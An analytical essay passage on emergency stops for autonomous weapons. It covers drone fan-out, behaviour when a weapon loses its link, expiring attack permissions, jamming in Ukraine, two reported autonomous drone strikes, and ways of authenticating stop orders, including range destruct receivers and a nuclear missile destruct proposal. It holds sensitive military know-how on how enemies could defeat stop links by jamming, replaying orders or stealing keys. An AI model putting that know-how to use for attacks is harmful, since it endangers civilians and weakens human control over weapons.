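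*FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drone fleets, describes fan-out, a measure researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can control. A simple version divides the time a drone can work unattended by the time a person spends on each interaction. If a drone needs a five-second instruction once a minute, one person can run 60 ÷ 5 = 12 drones. Fan-out is a poor guide to emergency stops because a munition that is tracking a weather radar by mistake can still work unattended. An army could stay within its fan-out limit while its operators fail to notice nearly every wrong target.

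In field studies by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations. The person could still direct the group as a whole, but judging whether each robot had the right target would take much more work.

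A single order to stop the whole swarm means the operator doesn't have to find the faulty drones, but it also stops the correct attacks. Suppose a fault sends five of 50 drones towards the wrong targets. Stopping all 50 prevents five mistaken attacks and cancels 45 correct ones. If the operator instead takes five seconds to find and stop each faulty drone, dealing with all five takes 25 seconds, by which time most of the five would have struck.

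The consequences of stopping all the drones depend on what they are doing. A commander can usually resume a search for radars the next day, but if drones shielding a ship from missiles stop for even a few seconds, the ship may be sunk. An operator who knows this will hesitate and so take longer to decide.

Designers could offer orders between these extremes that stop a group of drones, such as every drone within two kilometres of a town or every drone attacking radars. The right group depends on the fault. A bad target description affects every drone that carries it, so it makes sense to stop all attacks on that kind of target, while a damaged camera on one drone is a reason to stop only that drone. The operator won't always know which fault it is, so the default should probably be the larger group whenever a pause would do little harm.

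### Does the power to stop amount to control?

Someone who thinks that a stop gives people control over an autonomous weapon could argue as follows:

1. A person controls an attack if they can prevent it whenever it shouldn't go ahead.
2. A supervisor can do this if they know what the weapon is about to hit, have time to act and have a stop that works.
3. The supervisor knows what the weapon is about to hit.
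4. The supervisor has time to act.
5. The stop works.

If all five are true, the supervisor controls the attack.

The third premise was false for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because they relied on the computer's mistaken classification. A supervisor needs an independent way to check the classification, such as live video, a second sensor or a headquarters with a wider view. The F/A-18 case suggests that independence matters more than the number of people. The supervisor also needs to know how the weapon will respond. By Hawley's account, the tactical director was misled by a false missile track and also didn't realise that "ready" would lead to a launch.

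Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the weapon. If an uncrewed boat approaches a ship from five kilometres away at 10 metres a second, its supervisor has 500 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for the munition's operator. A government could make the premise hold for some weapons by requiring a minimum warning time, based on the slow reactions of ordinary operators in realistic exercises. That may be impossible for an interceptor fired at a ballistic missile.

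Even when a supervisor has the knowledge and the time to stop an attack, it is debatable whether being able to stop it amounts to controlling it. A train passenger who can pull the emergency brake can prevent a collision but isn't driving the train. Supporters of supervision can reply that the commander also chose the weapon, the area, the time and the kind of target. This is a good reply, but it means that control comes from all those choices together, and not from the ability to stop the attack alone.

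Governments that accept supervised weapons generally don't rely only on an operator's ability to stop them. The US directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from an extra review by senior officials if they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, but it still requires testing and training. China describes acceptable weapons as ones that humans can suspend at any time, and Turkey objects to constant control. Both positions leave room for supervision.

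Their strongest case is the massed missile attack, because a crew that had to approve each shot would be too slow. Hawley, who is otherwise pessimistic about supervision, agrees that such attacks clearly require a high level of automation. But he warns that US policy has long required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and that officials have accepted little more than "a warm body" at the control station as meeting the requirement.

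The ICRC and campaign groups treat the ability to stop a weapon as one necessary measure among several. The ICRC wants to keep the Geneva text's ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and its requirement to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. These measures apply before launch, so they still protect civilians when the supervisor is too slow to stop an attack.

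The campaign group Article 36 wants users to understand both the system and its likely effects where they use it. Its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* also supports limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and warns that automation bias could make human decisions nominal. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control.

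These measures make a stop more useful, since a supervisor can watch one small area more closely than a whole province. They also guard against mistakes that a supervisor can't see. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary use. An operator with clear video, plenty of time and a working stop might still not know that the soldiers had got off. This is one reason the ICRC would limit targets to things like tanks and warships.

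## Jamming and the weapon that loses contact

If a weapon is programmed to stop when it loses radio contact with its crew, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. If it is programmed to carry on, nobody can stop it until the jamming ends. Better radios make loss of contact less frequent, but the designer still has to program a response to it.

### What a weapon does when it hears nothing

Lost-link behaviour is what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. Designers have six main options, which differ in what an enemy can gain by jamming the link and in the risks they leave for civilians.

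| Lost-link behaviour | What the enemy gains by jamming | What civilians risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | Little, since the attack goes ahead | A mistaken attack that nobody can stop |
| Attack only approved targets | Protection for everything not yet approved | A bus pulling up beside an approved target |
| Hold | Delay, or safety if he can jam until the fuel runs out | An armed weapon overhead, low on fuel |
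| Return | Safety for now, and perhaps a trail back to the crew | A live warhead crossing other people's land |
| Disarm | A cancelled attack and an intact weapon to study | A falling airframe with explosive still in it |
| Destroy itself | One weapon fewer, for the price of some radio noise | Blast and wreckage below |

One compromise is to let a weapon that loses contact attack only approved targets, which is roughly what the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. This works for a missile whose crew picked out one ship. But the crew of an autonomous weapon has approved only a description, so every radar that fits it is in a sense already approved. The rule restricts such a weapon only if a person has to confirm a particular radar before the link fails. A munition that finds its first radar after the jamming starts must then not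 attack it.

Returning home depends on navigation, and an enemy who jams the command link may well jam satellite navigation too. An armed drone that tries to return without accurate navigation could be more dangerous than one that circles.

Designers can also put the options in sequence. A munition might hold for a minute in case the link comes back, then head for a preset area of open ground and disarm. Links often drop out for a second or two when the weapon passes behind a hill, so it also needs a rule for how long an outage must last before it counts as lost contact.

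### When stopping is the better bet

Suppose that a weapon has lost contact. Let q be the chance that it is about to make an attack its commander would stop, H the harm of that attack and V the value of a sound one. Carrying on risks an expected harm of qH, while stopping gives up an expected value of (1 − q)V. Stopping is therefore better when

qH > (1 − q)V, or equivalently q > V ÷ (V + H).

For the munition hunting radars, destroying one enemy radar counts as 1. If its commander would give up 19 enemy radars to avoid hitting one civilian weather radar, H is 19 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 20 = 5%. Over open country, perhaps 2% of the munition's attacks would be mistakes. The expected harm from carrying on is then 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 and the expected loss from stopping is 0.98, so it should carry on. Near the town, where q might be 10%, the expected harm is 1.9 and the expected loss is 0.9, so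 it should stop.

These numbers are invented, and people will argue most about H. The commander who sets it is not one of the people living beside the weather radar, and if he sets it low enough, every munition will continue its attack. The law also limits how far he can rely on this calculation. Nineteen sound attacks don't excuse one that he knows would be unlawful, so the rule applies only in cases of real doubt.

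Holding changes the result because the munition may still attack later. If the link returns in time 60% of the time, and the crew then stops any mistaken attack, holding gives up only 40% of V. The threshold falls to 0.4 ÷ 19.4, or about 2%. A munition with a 3% chance of being wrong should therefore hold, but it shouldn't destroy itself.

The rule becomes much less stable once the enemy learns it. Suppose an army flies 1,000 of these munitions and ordinary faults cut contact with 100. A fault that disables the radio may also damage the navigation, so assume 10 of the 100 are about to attack something they shouldn't. That is 10%, well above the threshold, so the army programs its munitions to stop when they lose contact.

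The enemy notices and jams another 400 munitions on their way to his radars. Only 8 of these (2%) were about to make a mistake, which brings the total to 18 of the 500 silent munitions, or 3.6%. Under the same rule, the army should now let them carry on. But jamming then no longer protects the radars, so the enemy has less reason to do it, and most silent munitions are again silent because of faults.

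A munition could partly avoid this problem by measuring radio noise. A jammer floods the receiver with noise, whereas a broken radio or a hill leaves it quiet, so the munition could stop when the receiver is quiet and continue when it is jammed. With these numbers that is the better policy, but it still produces 8 mistaken attacks that nobody can stop. The enemy may also jam regardless of how the munition responds, to blind the piloted drones in the same area.

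### Permission that runs out

A time-limited permission is an authorisation to attack that lapses unless the crew renews it by radio. The crew might allow attacks for the next ten seconds and send a renewal every two seconds. If the renewals stop arriving, the permission lapses and the weapon goes to its safe state. Jamming therefore cannot keep a dangerous weapon attacking for long, though it can stop an attack that should continue.

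Requiring renewals helps particularly with a swarm, because any drone that misses them stops, whereas it would go on attacking if it missed a stop order. The crew can still send a stop order, which works faster when the link is open.

The length of the permission determines how far the weapon can fly without anyone in control of it. At 50 metres a second, it can fly 500 metres on a 10-second permission and 6,000 metres on a 2-minute one. A shorter permission is safer but easier to jam. The last two columns below assume that a renewal is sent every two seconds and that a jammer has an 80% chance of blocking each one, independently of the others.

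| Permission | Uncontrolled flight at 50 m/s | Renewals that must fail in a row | Chance that they all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 500 m | 5 | 33% |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 km | 15 | 3.5% |
| 2 minutes | 6 km | 60 | About 1 in 650,000 |

Real jamming is rarely so easy to overcome, since a strong jammer close to the target may block every renewal. Suppose that it does so out to 5 kilometres. The munition needs 100 seconds to cross that distance. If the crew renews a 2-minute permission at the edge of the jammed area, it lasts until the munition reaches the target, whereas a 10-second permission lapses after 500 metres. Any permission long enough to get the munition to the target also lets it fly for 100 seconds with nobody able to stop it.

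The right length for a permission therefore depends on what else the weapon could reach. If the nearest town is 3 kilometres away and a munition flies at 50 metres a second, its permission must last less than 60 seconds to ensure it cannot reach the town. An uncrewed boat moving at 10 metres a second takes five times as long to cover that distance, so its permission can be five times as long. The crew could also load a map that shortens the permission near towns, provided the weapon can determine its position.

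Even a short permission can outlast an attack. The dive towards the weather radar took 7.5 seconds, so a 10-second permission renewed just as the dive began would still be valid at impact. A designer could require another renewal after the munition reports its target and before it dives, but this comes close to asking a person to approve every attack.

Frequent renewals also create risks. A transmitter that sends a message every two seconds helps the enemy find the crew. An enemy who could forge renewals could extend a permission that the crew wanted to end, so the weapon has to authenticate renewals as carefully as it does stop orders.

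### Keeping the link open

Spread-spectrum radios spread a message over many frequencies. One common version hops between them in a secret order shared only by the sender and receiver. An enemy who can't predict the next hop has to jam all the frequencies. If there are 100 channels, a 100-watt jammer puts only 1 watt into each.

Distance can cancel this advantage. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so the munition receives a signal 100 times stronger from a jammer 1 kilometre away than from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. As a munition approaches its target, it usually gets closer to the jammer and further from its crew.

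A directional antenna picks up signals mainly from one direction. On a munition flying towards the enemy, it can face back towards the crew and shut out much of the noise from ahead. It has to stay pointed at the crew while the munition turns and dives, and it does little against a jammer that lies in the same direction as the crew.

Relays, such as a second drone or a satellite, repeat the signal from a closer position or from above hills that would block it. They also give the enemy something else to jam or shoot down, and a satellite network may belong to a company that can switch it off.

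Fibre-optic drones avoid radio by unreeling a thin glass fibre that carries orders and video as light. In Ukraine, these drones can strike up to 30 kilometres from the front line, according to Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, and the enemy can't jam their signal. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* adds that they are much harder to detect because they don't rely on radio. But the fibre can snag on a tree or snap, and the spool leaves less weight for the warhead or the battery. Fibre is also unsuitable for a boat on a month's patrol, and fifty drones trailing fibres would get in each other's way. A drone whose fibre breaks still needs a lost-link behaviour.

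Stop orders and renewals contain far less data than video. Live video might need a million bits a second, and a stop order perhaps a hundred bits in total. If the transmitter takes a full second to send those hundred bits, each gets 10,000 times as much energy as a bit of video sent at the same power. An order can therefore get through jamming that blocks the video. The crew can then still stop the munition but can't see whether they should. If, as a precaution, they stop renewing permission whenever they lose the video, the enemy can end the attack by jamming the video, which takes far less power than blocking the renewals.

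### How jamming changed the drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have spent years jamming each other's drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, describes a race between drones and jammers that fibre-optic cable made largely obsolete in 2024. The next year, armies began building AI into drones in earnest. Frontline units mostly use it for narrow tasks such as steering a drone during the last part of its flight, especially where jamming cuts the link.

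The website Trench Art dates the large-scale use of this onboard guidance to 2025 for small explosive quadcopters and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The software can steer a drone to a precise hit even after the operator has lost contact. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, who found that with such software one or two drones per target often sufficed "rather than eight or nine". An army that gets these results has little reason to return to drones that fail when jammed.

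With most of these drones, an operator has already picked the target, so they amount to a mass deployment of the second option in the table of lost-link behaviours. They aren't autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But if a civilian car stops beside the target after the link is lost, the operator can't call off the strike and probably doesn't know about the car.

It is less clear how often drones go further and choose targets themselves. Kostiuk and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that human operators kept control over lethal decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise called fully autonomous warfare an aspiration. By June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) was reporting that AI-guided drones were increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevented direct control.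 These accounts don't strictly conflict, since crews may not allow drones to use this ability, but jamming gives crews a strong reason to start allowing it.

AI-assisted targeting also often fails in cluttered places, according to a source quoted in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. Trees confuse the software, and it sometimes mistakes the glint of a puddle for a vehicle. Operators therefore have to double-check what it has locked onto, which they can't do once the drone has lost contact. In terms of the decision rule, jamming may be most common where q is highest.

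Neither army has given up on communication links with its drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that a draft Russian strategy includes investment in protected radio communications and interference-resistant navigation. A separate programme would put 292 satellites in low orbit, which Bondar interprets partly as a way to keep drones connected even if full autonomy doesn't arrive. A state that builds such links for its own reasons could send stop orders over them at little extra cost.

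### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, said at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy that autonomous drones had killed soldiers two years earlier. New Scientist published his claim on 10 June, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

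By Kokhanovskyy's account, a unit sent ten quadcopters to search a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator" mode. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian summary of the report. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

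The evidence for this is thin. It rests on one man whose company makes drones, there is no video of the attack, and Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. An inspection afterwards can find bodies and a burnt truck, but it can't establish whether one of the soldiers was trying to surrender when the drone found him. On the other hand, Kokhanovskyy seems unlikely to have invented the story at an embassy event, because Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. He did say that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban.

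If the account is true, the crew chose the area and the moment of launch but could not intervene after the switch to full autonomy. An emergency stop would have required a communications link, which the test deliberately omitted. The most useful safeguard was perhaps the quadcopters' small batteries, which would soon have ended the search whatever the software did.

### The drone without antennas

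The second case left better evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators came to that conclusion:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
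- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, which cost a few hundred dollars each.
- The computer's memory was not encrypted, and experts could read both its terrain images and the code that listed its kinds of target.

Radio silence alone doesn't rule out a receiver, because a drone that only receives orders transmits nothing. The missing antennas are better evidence that the drone had no receiver, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without antennas might follow a programmed route to a fixed point. The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore depends mostly on the code, which Ukrainian experts have examined but outsiders have not. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and the Times article does not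 show the one that killed the three people.

Bondar told the Times that, if the findings held up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI guidance. Nvidia confirmed that the module in the photographs was its product. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the company doesn't sell the module in Russia but that resellers do.

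The drone's degree of autonomy is also debatable. Its operators had directed it towards a particular gas station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On arrival it apparently looked for propane tanks, which its software had learned to recognise, but it hit the wall of a building beside the station. Arguably, people chose the target and the machine chose only where to hit it. This hardly matters for an emergency stop, because nobody could reach the drone after launch. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* likewise reports that the system could operate "without components for remote piloting".

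A working emergency stop might not have saved anyone, because it helps only if the operator wants to use it. These operators had sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city. Live video could have shown them people sheltering nearby, but nothing in the reports suggests that they would have called off the attack. Emergency deactivation can prevent harm from mistakes and changed circumstances, but it does not stop an operator who intends to attack civilians.

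Generalizing from both cases, the legal scholar Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch still matters for deciding who is liable, and nobody can verify afterwards what the drone saw. The first claim is probably right, but the second is too strong, since investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered terrain images and code from a drone's computer. They were lucky that it was unencrypted, though, and a manufacturer that learns of the recovery will encrypt the next one.

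Designers probably leave out a receiver because it gives the enemy something to attack. Cost is unlikely to be the main reason, since a drone that carries a computer worth several hundred dollars could probably carry a simple radio as well. Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea of systems that select targets independently, according to the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. Neither army can easily accept being the only one whose drones stop when jammed.

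A weapon without a receiver can have only the limits built into it before launch. After launch, its operators cannot correct it or call it off, even if a ceasefire is declared or they change their minds. Even a perfectly reliable boundary around the Zaporizhzhia gas station would have permitted the strike, because the operators had sent the drone there.

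## False stop orders and how to authenticate real ones

A weapon with a receiver needs a way to tell its own crew's stop order from one sent by the enemy. Codes that do this are inexpensive and, if they are long enough, practically impossible to guess. Keeping their keys secret is much harder, because some weapons carrying them will come down on enemy-held ground.

### A key, a code and a counter

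Before launch, the crew of a loitering munition loads the same secret key, a long random number, into the munition and their control station. To send the order "munition 27, disarm", the station computes a short code, called a message authentication code, from the key and the message, and sends it with the message. The munition repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and disarms only if the two codes match. Changing any part of the message changes the code unpredictably, so an enemy who intercepts the order can't turn it into one for munition 28.

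The code does not prevent a replay, in which the enemy records a genuine order and sends it again. If the crew suspends attacks at noon and lifts the suspension at 12:10, the enemy could play the noon recording at 12:15. The munition would stop again, because the message and the code are both genuine. To prevent this, the station numbers its orders and includes the number when it calculates the code. The munition stores the highest number it has accepted and ignores any order whose number isn't higher.

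Even with a counter, an enemy can replay an order that the munition never received. If jamming blocks the order and the crew sends nothing after it, the enemy can deliver a recording an hour later, and the munition will accept it because it has not received that number before. A time stamp prevents this, because the munition can reject any order more than, say, 30 seconds old. But the munition then needs an accurate clock, and if the clock is wrong by more than 30 seconds, it may reject every genuine order. A counter needs no clock, though a back-up control station has to know the latest number or the munition will reject its orders as old.

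### How long guessing takes

A code of *n* bits, or binary digits, has 2ⁿ possible values. An enemy who sends 1,000 guesses a second for an hour makes 3.6 million guesses. Against a 64-bit code, the chance that one of them is right is

3,600,000 ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0000000000002,

or about 2 in 10 trillion. A 16-bit code has only 65,536 values, so the same effort would succeed about 55 times, or roughly once a minute. The table also gives the chance of stopping at least one drone in a swarm of fifty, assuming that each drone has its own key and checks every guess.

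| Length of code | Chance against one drone in an hour | Chance against at least one of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | Near certain | Near certain |
| 32 bits | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 24 |
| 40 bits | 1 in 305,000 | 1 in 6,100 |
| 64 bits | 1 in 5 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

A designer could instead keep a short code and limit the number of tries. But if the receiver shuts down after ten wrong codes, an enemy can block the real order by sending ten. Lengthening the code from 32 to 64 bits avoids this problem and adds only a third of a second, even over a 100-bit-per-second link.

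An enemy is therefore more likely to steal the key or attack the software than to guess the code. They might bribe someone at a depot, read the key out of a captured weapon, or find a programming error that lets a message skip the check. A longer code doesn't prevent any of these.

### One key for the fleet or one for each weapon

If an army loads the same key into 500 drones, it can stop them all with one order. But every drone then carries the secret that controls the others. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of falling into enemy hands with its key still readable, independently of the rest. The chance that the enemy gets the key is

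1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

If each drone had its own key, the enemy would still recover about five keys, but they would stop only the drones he already has.

Separate keys make a mass stop slower. If each order takes 20 milliseconds to send, stopping all 500 drones one after another takes 10 seconds. Somebody also has to load the keys and record which drone has which. A common shortcut is to calculate each drone's key from its serial number and a master key that stays at headquarters. Headquarters then has only one secret to store, but anyone who steals it can stop every drone.

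Public-key signatures let a drone authenticate orders without storing any secret. The sender signs an order with a private key, and each drone checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. An enemy who takes apart a captured drone therefore learns nothing that helps forge an order.

| Scheme | What one captured drone gives the enemy | Orders needed to stop 500 drones |
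|---|---|---|
| One fleet key | The power to stop all 500 | 1 |
| Ten group keys | The power to stop a group of 50 | 10 |
| One key per drone | Nothing he can use on other drones | 500 |
| Public-key signature | Nothing he can use on other drones | 1 |

Signatures are much longer than authentication codes. A common modern type has 512 bits and would take about five seconds to send at 100 bits a second, about two-thirds of the munition's 7.5-second dive at the weather radar. Signatures designed to resist future quantum computers are even longer. An army could use signatures for orders to stop the whole fleet and short codes with individual keys for urgent orders to one weapon.

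No authentication scheme protects against someone who replaces the keys before launch. A depot worker who loads a false public key gives control of the stop to whoever holds the matching private key. Authentication proves only that the sender had the key, so a keyholder can still send a stop order without a good reason.

### How missile ranges destroy their own missiles

Test ranges have long used remote stops on missiles and rockets. The vehicle carries a command destruct receiver, which can set off explosive charges or shut down the engine. A safety officer on the ground tracks it and sends the stop order if it heads somewhere dangerous.

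The Range Commanders Council, which brings together the main US test ranges, sets common rules for these systems in its standard 319. The current edition, *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), requires that the receiver get a valid "arm" command before it accepts "terminate", and that termination be irreversible. Encrypted receivers must also pass tests showing that they don't produce false commands when the power is repeatedly switched on and off, or when there is interference on other frequencies up to a million times stronger than the weakest signal on which the receiver must work.

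The older receivers detect audio tones on an FM radio signal. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes two common types. The simpler type uses three tones in a basic sequence. The "high alphabet" type uses a pattern of eleven characters made up of tones, which is harder to imitate but still not encrypted.

Ranges relied partly on high transmitter power for protection. An FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal, so they used kilowatt-level transmitters to drown out others, according to the Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002). On secure missions, the ranges also never broadcast the real destruct codes before launch, and tested the link with a harmless command instead.

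In March 1999 a Global Hawk surveillance drone was lost to an inadvertent termination, which led the US Air Force to look into encrypting destruct links. Tow also lists an inadvertent termination in November 2001 involving the Strategic Target System, a rocket used as a missile-defence target. He doesn't give the cause of either, and both could have happened without an enemy's involvement. One question in the Range Commanders Council's study was whether a new design would prevent one range from accidentally destroying another's vehicle.

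The resulting Enhanced Flight Termination System encrypts its commands. The study proposed a 64-bit message that included a 16-bit number for the range, 4 bits for the transmitter and 20 bits for the vehicle. That makes 40 bits that the receiver knows in advance, the number the US National Security Agency (NSA) had recommended for authentication. The transmitter encrypts the whole message with a cipher called Triple DES. If someone without the key sends a message, the receiver decrypts it into what are effectively random bits, and the chance that all 40 match is

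1 ÷ 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion.

The known bits therefore do the same job as a separate authentication code. Accepting more than one value weakens the check. If a vehicle crosses eight ranges and its receiver accepts all eight range numbers, a random message is eight times more likely to pass.

The encryption isn't meant to keep the order secret, since "an exploding missile is not a subtle event", as the study puts it. Encryption also doesn't help against jamming.

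The message includes a 12-bit counter, which allows 4,096 numbers. Because the transmitter sends its current command continuously, the study suggested that the receiver accept any number equal to or higher than the last one. The receiver would then reject old recordings with lower numbers, so a range could rehearse its real arm and destruct commands by radio before launch without giving an eavesdropper anything useful.

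The same rule would be dangerous for a weapon whose permission to attack lapses unless the crew renews it. Someone could extend the permission indefinitely by replaying the latest renewal, so each renewal needs a time stamp or a higher number than the one before.

The study began in April 2000, but production equipment did not fly until July 2010, on a drone called Global Observer. Tow reports that by March 2011 the system had supported about 40 ground tests and 40 flights without a failure. This is encouraging, but 80 successes in a row would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 3%. The Range Commanders Council requires a reliability of 99.9% with 95% confidence. Proving that by trials alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. In practice, the ranges rely on strict design rules and component tests. The 2025 edition dropped its sections on high-alphabet receivers.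 Honeywell's *EFTR80-1* is one of the encrypted receivers on the market.

### Why a test range is easier than a battlefield

A range controls the ground beneath the flight and keeps people out of the hazardous area. Its transmitters are usually the strongest nearby. On a battlefield, the enemy may be far closer to the weapon than its crew, so transmitter power no longer provides protection and can become a weakness.

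Losing a test missile means losing money and perhaps some data, but it rarely leaves anyone undefended. Test ranges can therefore use fail-safes that destroy a vehicle when it loses its command link. To prevent needless losses, the standard allows engineers to connect two receivers so that the vehicle is destroyed only if both lose the link. If each receiver wrongly reports a lost link on 1% of flights, independently of the other, both do so on only one flight in 10,000. But jamming would affect both receivers at once, and it is most likely on a battlefield.

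Key custody is probably the biggest difference. The Range Commanders Council's study accepted using one key for several missions, provided that receivers containing it stay in a controlled environment while the key is in use. A munition leaves any such environment when it crosses the front line. According to the study, it might be possible to build receivers from which nobody could extract the key, but the NSA treated this as a matter of risk management rather than taking it for granted.

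Ranges also handle few vehicles at a time. The study's ideal transmitter would control 12 at once, and the improved system NASA and the Air Force were building in 2011 was meant to support five per mission. An army might have to distribute, replace and cancel keys for thousands of drones while some of its headquarters are under attack. The ranges' record is good evidence that encrypted stop orders work, but it offers little evidence about whether an army could keep its keys secret during a war.

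### The Key Safety Switch Protocol

In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, the Nairobi researcher Nyagudi Musandu proposed a "codified key" safety switch for lethal autonomous weapons. The keys are descriptions of targets, not secret numbers. The weapon compiles them from its own sensor data and uses them to decide whether it may fire.

The weapon goes through a cycle of ten steps. It starts searching, identifies a target, labels it hostile, friendly or neutral, and fires if the label is hostile. It then assesses the damage and attacks again if the target is still a threat. After completing the mission, alone or with the help of other weapons, it learns from the data, receives new restrictions during maintenance and starts again.

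The switch operates within this cycle in three stages. Sensors record features of the target such as its location, movement, emissions and markings. Software turns these into a key divided into segments, including a time stamp, whether the target is a combatant, its assumed value and how much fuel and ammunition the weapon has left. The key then goes to a command module and a set of 14 switching rules:

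- Three rules start an attack, in response to a pre-programmed target, a hostile act or behaviour that the weapon has learned to recognise as hostile.
- One invites a human operator to carry out an attack that isn't forbidden.
- Three prevent an attack because it is unlawful, the target has surrendered or the key contains errors.
- One aborts an attack already under way if the weapon discovers a mistake.
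- Three disarm or destroy a weapon that can't move or that someone has captured.
- One applies when hostilities end, for instance when a ceasefire timetable takes effect.
- Two determine whether a new key replaces an earlier one.

If a key triggers more than one rule, the command module registers a "key clash", cancels any pending action and waits for another key. This is a good default for attacks. For example, if someone fires at the weapon during a ceasefire, the rules for hostile acts and ceasefires clash, and the weapon holds its fire.

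The same default could be dangerous for a stranded weapon. Read literally, one rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move and another destroys it. Both would apply, so the command module would cancel both and leave the weapon armed. A fixed order of priority, with disarming first, would solve this, but the protocol doesn't include one.

Musandu assumes that the commander has already judged the mission militarily necessary and the expected harm proportionate. He also assumes very good sensors. If the loitering munition mistakes the civilian weather radar for a military one, its key will contain the word "hostile" and the switch will allow the attack. The rule for aborting mistaken attacks might still prevent it, but that rule relies on the same sensors.

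The paper sensibly says that a weapon may use unsupervised learning (finding patterns without human guidance) to hold back from an attack but not to start one. This fits poorly with the rule that lets the weapon attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile.

Authentication is the largest gap in Musandu's paper. Weapons exchange keys with each other and with command centres, and Musandu warns of "induced attacks" caused by tampering or deception, but he gives no method for checking who sent a key. An enemy might be able to stop the weapons by inserting a false ceasefire timetable, or start an attack by inserting a false description. The paper also has no response times, test results or source code, which Musandu expressly left out of its scope.

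Engineers could add a message authentication code to every key that weapons exchange without changing the rest of the design. This would protect against forged keys but not wrong descriptions. The protocol is more useful as a list of occasions when a weapon should stop, such as surrender or capture, than as a way to carry out a stop order.

### Destroying a nuclear missile after launch

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed putting a remote destruct system on nuclear missiles. Many US nuclear weapons had electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use, but nobody could stop a missile after launch. Frankel thought this was odd, since missiles on test flights did have destruct systems. He also noted that a 1971 agreement already required the United States and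 the Soviet Union to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon launched by accident.

Under his proposal, radars and infrared satellites would detect the launch and alert a control centre. National leaders would decide whether to abort, and a satellite would relay the destruct code to the missile. The country in the missile's path would immediately receive the missile's position and course. There would be roughly 20 minutes to do all this with an intercontinental missile, compared with seconds for a diving munition.

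Frankel calculated that a transmitter in high orbit would need only about 12 watts, a figure that allows for natural radio noise but not for jamming. Leaving out jamming is reasonable for an accidental launch, because the country about to be hit has every reason to let the order through. The operators of a drone heading for the wrong target can't assume the enemy will do the same, since it usually won't know that the signal it is jamming is a stop order.

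Each missile would have its own random 32-bit destruct code and would accept only a limited number of tries. With 100 tries, the chance of guessing one missile's code is

100 ÷ 2³² ≈ 1 in 43 million.

The code needs no counter, because using it destroys the only missile that would accept it. To send a new code safely from the missile field to the control centre, Frankel suggested combining it with a random key of the same length. Where two digits match, the sender writes 1, and where they differ, 0:

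| | |
|---|---|
| Destruct code | 011010 |
| Random key | 110110 |
| Number sent | 010011 |

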